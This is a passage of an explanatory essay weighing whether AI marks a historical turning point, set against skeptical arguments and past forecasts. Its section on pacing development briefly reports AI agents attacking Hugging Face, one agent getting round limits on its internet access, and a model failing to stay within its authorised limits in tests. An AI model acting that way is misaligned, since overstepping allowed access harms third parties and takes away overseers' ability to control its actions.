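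This is acceleration in the strict sense, but outsiders can't check it properly. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the fullest account of the evidence's limits. METR's overall estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying this evidence could help competitors go faster.

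The change is much smaller among released models. Epoch AI gave GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year, compared with its estimated trend of 14 points a year since September 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump and otherwise steady progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. He may be right, but for now the case for acceleration depends on one company's private data.

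Results in mathematics are easier to check. The start-up Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an open question since 2008 about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. Clark reports that the system had a complete proof on the third day and that it passed a check by Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. People still have to confirm that the formal version states the original conjecture correctly. Altman wrote in 2025 that systems that could work out new insights would probably arrive in 2026, and he seems to have been right about mathematics.

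Mathematics is also the field where Narayanan and Kapoor's obstacles matter least. Proving a theorem requires no patients, factories or permits, and a computer can check the proof within hours. In his lecture, Clark himself warned that having many AI-designed drugs would be of little use if doctors could test only a handful.

Other tests show large gaps in models' abilities. Realtime-Bench gives models tasks in which a slow decision fails, such as buying a ticket before it sells out. GPT-6 Astra passed 36% of them, the highest score, although models that reason at length reach 70% or even 80% when the clock stops while they think. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, which asks about things a picture implies, such as whether a bookcase has room for more books, people score about 93% and Astra about 54%. These failures matter for the normal-technology view because ordinary jobs require many small judgements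 of this kind. But scores on other tests have risen quickly, so it would be unwise to expect the gaps to last for decades.

### How far AI has spread

*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites Census Bureau surveys in which the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If that pace of six points a year continued, half of firms would use AI in about five years. Electric motors took about twenty years to go from less than 5% of factory power to half.

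The comparison makes AI adoption look more advanced than it is, because a firm can count as a user without having reorganised anything. The motor figures measure how much of the work electricity did, whereas the AI figures are closer to a count of factories that owned at least one motor. Even by this looser measure, four firms in five did not report using AI at a time when it was solving open problems in mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this gap between capability and adoption.

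Employment has changed even less. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2026), economists at Stanford, find no widespread displacement of workers, but they do find that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. Companies may be leaving junior posts unfilled because AI can do the simpler work, which would be an early sign of a larger change. The gap could also be an ordinary adjustment like those that followed other office technologies. If it spread to older workers, that would support the first explanation.

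Transformer offers a reason why change may seem slower than it is. By late 2025, AI was already good enough for the questions most people asked a chatbot, so they hardly noticed when it improved. The largest gains were in coding agents, which most people never use. This explains why the public may underestimate what AI can do, but it wouldn't explain slow change in economic statistics, which don't depend on what people notice.

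### What each side expects next

The table puts the main predictions in order of size.

| Source | Size of turning point | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | General-purpose technology | Effects unfold over decades |
| Altman | Like the industrial revolution, perhaps larger | Robots that do real-world tasks may arrive in 2027 |
| Clark | Like the industrial revolution, perhaps larger | US output could reach $44 trillion by 2030 |
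| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Like the industrial revolution, perhaps larger | A century of progress within a decade, once AI matches human researchers |
| AI Futures Project | Possible end of human-led history | An AI researcher better than any human by 2027 |
| Musk | End of human-led history | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2027 |

Several of these dates moved closer in 2026. Clark now thinks it more likely that AI will be able to build its successors without people in 2027 than in 2028. According to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares*, the AI Futures Project brought its forecast forward by five months, mainly because of METR's findings at Anthropic. It puts the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

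The predictions for 2027 have the merit of being testable soon. If AI still can't do most office work at the end of 2028, the AI Futures Project's forecast will have been too early, whatever happens later. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of change over decades is harder to disprove, but it would be seriously undermined if hospitals and courts let AI make important decisions unsupervised within a few years, or if American output grew at anything like 10% a year.

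AI companies could also keep making fast progress for some time while change elsewhere stays slow. This would look like a new age to someone at Anthropic and like a normal technology to a hospital manager. It couldn't last indefinitely if AI kept improving, because the widening gap between what AI can do and what businesses do with it would give new firms a stronger reason to build themselves around AI from the start.

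### Calls to pace development

In 2026 some AI companies deliberately slowed down, although forecasts often treat the pace of AI as outside their control. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In September it announced a wider pause when another agent got round restrictions on its internet access. Reuters reported that month that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits during internal tests.

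On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's company supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump opposed it. In Bangkok a month later, Clark asked for international rules and "restraint" in developing the technology.

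These decisions show that the speed of progress depends partly on what people choose, but not yet that companies will choose to go much slower. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that Amodei published his essay while METR was inside Anthropic, finding that the company's models were improving twice as fast as a year before. Pauses of a few weeks are small compared with an acceleration that gained a year. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts to METR's report, saying the missing details could give others a roadmap for going faster. He may be right, but the cuts also make it harder for governments to judge how urgent a slowdown is.

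Investors add to the pressure from rivals. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November and rose 17% above their offer price, so it now has public shareholders who bought in expecting growth. Its managers could defend a long pause much more easily if governments required all its rivals to pause too.

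## Arguments against believing that one lives at a turning point

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, asks how he should adjust to "living through the singularity". Someone who knows nothing about AI could still doubt that Clark is living through one. People have often believed that they lived at a decisive moment, some of them had personal reasons to hope so, and very few people can live at one.

### The claim recurs

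ITIF collects examples of people who thought they lived at a turning point. When Henry Adams saw the huge dynamo at the Paris exhibition of 1900, he felt his "historical neck broken by the sudden irruption of forces totally new". In 1970 Toffler wrote that the change under way was probably bigger than the industrial revolution, and comparable only with the shift from barbarism to civilization. In 2014 Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT announced a "second machine age". They compared computing to a chessboard on which the grains of rice double with each square, so that the enormous numbers come in the second half. They wrote that an older technology had gone through only three or four doublings.

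*Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (MacAskill, 2020) gives a much earlier example. In the third century BCE, Li Si, an adviser to the ruler of Qin, urged him to conquer the rival Chinese states at once, calling this "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill thinks people make such claims because they see the importance of events around them more easily than that of distant events. ITIF adds that nobody gets much attention by saying that the pace of change is normal. It also thinks people notice the few things that change quickly, such as their phones, and overlook the many that hardly change.

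Some of these claims were partly right, however. Qin did unify China, and emperors ruled the country for most of the next two thousand years. Adams was right that electricity would transform industry, though wrong that thought would reach its limit in 1921. Toffler wrote a year before the first microprocessor, but also just before American productivity growth fell. Brynjolfsson and McAfee published during a decade of slow growth, which continued until the decade ended. In the three modern cases the technology was important, but the predicted sudden break in the overall pace of change didn't follow.

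People in many periods have claimed to live at a turning point, and some versions of that claim can be true every time. World output grew faster in the nineteenth century than ever before, and faster still in the twentieth, so a person who said in 1900 or 1960 that the world had never changed so fast was probably right. The earlier claims are mainly a reason to doubt the stronger claim that the present is *the* decisive moment, because most people who claim that have to be wrong.

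If people announce turning points whether or not one is happening, their announcements are almost no evidence for or against one, so any real evidence has to come from elsewhere. People also miss real turning points, as the first farmers probably did.

We also tend to remember bold forecasts and forget cautious ones. A 1970s survey by the British AI researcher Donald Michie suggested that most computer scientists did not expect human-level AI by 2014, a correct forecast that is rarely quoted.

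### The Maes–Garreau law

In the early 1990s Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her male colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. She collected public predictions of when this would be possible and compared each date with the year in which the forecaster would turn seventy. According to a colleague who described her 1993 talk, the dates matched for every forecaster. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine turned the observation into a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), which he named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. The law states that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime or, in its popular form, just before the forecaster's death.

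The original evidence is weak. Maes didn't keep her data. Kelly made a new list and found that about half of the forecasters expected the singularity before they died, but he assumed that everyone would live to 100. A forty-year-old who named any date in the next sixty years would therefore count as one of them. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, the year he predicts, so his forecast meets Kelly's criterion but not Maes's.

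Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the law on a database of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Chance could easily produce that result, since a fifth of dates spread evenly over fifty years would fall in any ten-year window.

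AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* compared forecasters' ages with how long they expected to wait for AI, using a later version of the same data. If people expected AI at the end of their lives, a forecaster aged seventy would predict a much shorter wait than one aged thirty. The correlation was −0.017, practically zero. AI Impacts takes this as evidence that wishful thinking does not strongly influence AI forecasts in general. It allows that the law might still hold for mind uploading, which would save the forecaster's life more directly than human-level AI would.

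The database also showed that forecasters often put AI about 15 to 25 years ahead. Such a date is soon enough to make the forecaster's work seem relevant, but too late for anyone to check it during the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made the same kind of predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

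Armstrong also found that 54% of predictions by people working specifically on artificial general intelligence fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. The difference could come from professional bias, but it may only reflect who chooses the field, since people who expect general AI soon are more likely to make a career of it.

### The comparison with religion

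Critics sometimes call the singularity the "Rapture of the Nerds", after the belief of some Christians that God will take the faithful up to heaven before the world's final troubles. Garreau wrote about "almost religious beliefs" surrounding the singularity. Believers in both expect that ordinary history will soon end and that some people alive then will never die, and they work out the date from patterns in the past. When the date passes, they may announce a new one, much as Musk has kept moving his date for AGI.

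The belief's resemblance to religion is a good reason to ask how someone came to hold it, and to be especially wary of the parts that fulfil a wish. Immortality, for example, doesn't follow from faster AI research. But the resemblance can't settle whether the belief is true. A forecast of nuclear war also describes fire from the sky and the end of civilization, and during the Cold War two governments had the weapons to make it happen.

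It is useful to ask what would change the believer's mind. A forecast that AI will do most office work by the end of 2028 can turn out to be wrong, and someone who then gives it up was not treating it as a prophecy. Someone who says only that the singularity is near has set no date by which the claim could fail.

### MacAskill's argument from probability

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", the period that determines whether humanity survives its most dangerous centuries. MacAskill made this claim precise enough to argue against by defining the influence of a time as the amount of good one could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources then, rather than investing them for later. He then asks how likely it is that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live.

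MacAskill assumes that, before looking at any evidence, you should treat yourself as a random member of everyone who will ever live. If humanity survives for the billion years or so that the Earth stays habitable, with a billion people per century, that is 10,000 trillion people. If they also settle a thousandth of the stars in the galaxy, with as many people around each, the total is about a trillion trillion. Your chance of being among the million most influential is then one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row.

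Evidence can overcome very low odds. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, yet we rightly believe it when we see it. But if the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the claim that we live at the hinge of history is like the perfect order, because people are much more likely to believe it through bad reasoning than because it is true.

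Even if only a hundred trillion people are still to come, the probability that one lives at a turning point is 1 in 100 million before considering any evidence. Raising it to 1 in 10 would require evidence that is about ten million times as likely if the belief is true as if it is false. For a clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance, this ratio is about 3.

He also argues that a well-educated European in 1600 who wanted to do good would have achieved more by leaving money to us, because people then believed in witches, accepted slavery and knew nothing of most threats to humanity. By the same reasoning, our descendants will probably know more than we do, so they should be able to use resources better.

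Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, replies that the first calculation takes humanity's survival for granted, whereas Parfit's point was that we might not survive. Suppose there is an even chance that 10 people will ever live and an even chance that a million will. Your chance of being the most influential of them is half of 1 in 10 plus half of 1 in a million, or roughly 1 in 20. This is far higher than the 1 in 500,000 you would get by using the average number of people, which is about 500,000.

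Similarly, if there is a 10% chance that today's 7.7 billion people are the last, the chance of being among the million most influential people from now on is at least 1 in 77,000. That is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure. But almost all the increase comes from futures in which humanity dies out, so it gives little support to the belief that we will shape an interstellar civilization.

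Mogensen also finds the argument from past experience odd. It requires us to be more influential than everyone who lived before us, which is the kind of claim that MacAskill's starting assumption makes suspicious. It also depends on separating spending from investment, which is hard when the spending is meant to benefit the distant future.

Ord objects to the starting assumption and proposes one that gives earlier people a better chance of being influential. MacAskill answers that Ord's version would have led us to expect that the most influential people lived in the past, and that it depends too heavily on which group of people one counts.

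MacAskill's tiny probability also applies to a much bigger claim than most people make about AI. Farming and industry were both turning points, though neither had to be the most important event in a billion years. Two such changes in 12,000 years is one every sixty centuries, so the starting chance that our century contains another is about 1 in 60. Raising that to even odds would take evidence about sixty times as likely if AI is the third such change as if it isn't. Good evidence could meet that standard, although it is demanding.

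MacAskill considered rapid growth the best argument against his conclusion. If technology determines humanity's future, a period of rapid invention is more likely to contain the decisive invention. He answered that this makes the next few thousand years special, but not our lifetimes in particular.

By 2025 he had largely changed his mind. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with a podcast, that he had been keeping an informal count of whether people who expected broad trends to continue predicted events better than people who reasoned from the details of a case. By his count, the second group had done better on the spread of Covid, the arrival of vaccines, solar power and AI.

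He wished he had kept a more formal count, and he acknowledged that superforecasters don't share his views. He may also have remembered these examples because the people he knew had got them right. His other reason seems better. Spending on AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once, so AI may well advance unusually far during those years.

### "This Can't Go On"

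Karnofsky argues in *This Can't Go On* that the present is exceptional whatever happens next, an idea MacAskill traces to Hanson. Suppose the world economy grows by 2% a year, slower than it grows now. After 8,200 years it would be 1.02^8200, or about 3 × 10^70, times its present size. Karnofsky's high estimate for the number of atoms in the galaxy is about 5 × 10^69. Nobody could travel beyond the galaxy in that time without going faster than light, so each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's.

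If growth cannot continue at its current rate for another 8,200 years, it has to slow, stop or collapse before then. It could speed up first, but then it would reach the limit sooner. An economy that doubled every year could keep doing so for at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month for about 20. So ours is probably one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be.

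Karnofsky's *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* addresses some readers' objection that people could keep making life better without using more material. The objection has some force, because GDP measures what people pay for things, not how much material they use. But the improvements would still have to continue at 2% a year for longer than writing has existed. Energy may set an earlier limit. Karnofsky cites a calculation that energy use growing by 2.3% a year would require the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

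The argument exposes a weakness in MacAskill's. The billion years he considers contain ten million centuries, and if no more than about 80 of them can have economic growth like ours, a century picked at random has at most a 1 in 120,000 chance of being one of them. Yet we know from ordinary economic statistics that we live in one. The general rule that our time can't be special is therefore false in at least one respect.

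Karnofsky's arithmetic tells us much less about AI than about how long growth can last. Some replied to him, in effect, that a limit thousands of years away doesn't matter now. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* he says he tries to look at history like an observer billions of years old, to whom today's growth has only just begun. On that scale 8,000 years is very short, but it is most of the time since people began to farm. Growth could fade slowly over the next five centuries, with no explosion and no collapse, and Karnofsky's arithmetic would still be right.

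### How the dated forecasts have done

The table shows how some well-known forecasts stood in late 2026.

| Forecast | Status |
|---|---|
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, by 2000 | Did not happen |
| Vinge, 1993: the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years | Wrong on any ordinary reading |
| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
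| Kurzweil: AI that can do everything a human can by 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil: human intelligence multiplied a billionfold by 2045 | Open |

Vinge made both forecasts in the same essay. The first, quoted in History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*, continues: "Shortly thereafter, the human era will be ended." Its thirty years ran out in 2023. A defender could say that the language models of that year were already the "technological means", but only a superhuman system built by the same methods would prove it. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) stood by the second forecast, which gave a wider range of dates. AI now beats nearly everyone at mathematics but does much worse than ordinary people at some simple judgements about pictures, so it would have to improve a good deal by 2030 for that forecast to come true.

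Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86% in 2010, according to *Machines of Loving Grace*, which adds that some outside estimates are much lower. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* describes two checks published on the forum LessWrong. The first found his predictions for 2009 about evenly divided between right and wrong. For the second, 34 volunteers assessed 105 statements that he had made in 1999 about the year 2019. Slashdot gives the results:

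| Verdict on the 2019 predictions | Share |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

Many of Kurzweil's failed forecasts concerned virtual reality. He expected phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that people couldn't tell whether the caller was in the room. His forecasts were usually too early. If about half of his ten-year forecasts and a quarter of his twenty-year forecasts come true, a forty-year forecast deserves little confidence. His AI forecast for 2029 could still do better than this record suggests, because AI has advanced faster than virtual reality.

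Sceptics have also been wrong, usually about what AI would be able to do. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at the board game Go, but it took only nineteen. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected a score of about 13% by the middle of 2022, but the best system scored 50%. In 2022 Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". His complaints about reliability still have some basis, but systems built on deep learning now prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove.

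Enthusiasts and sceptics have mostly been wrong about different things. Enthusiasts predicted when a machine would be able to do everything, and their dates have kept passing without one. Sceptics named particular tasks they thought machines would not manage for a long time, and machines have often managed them within a few years.
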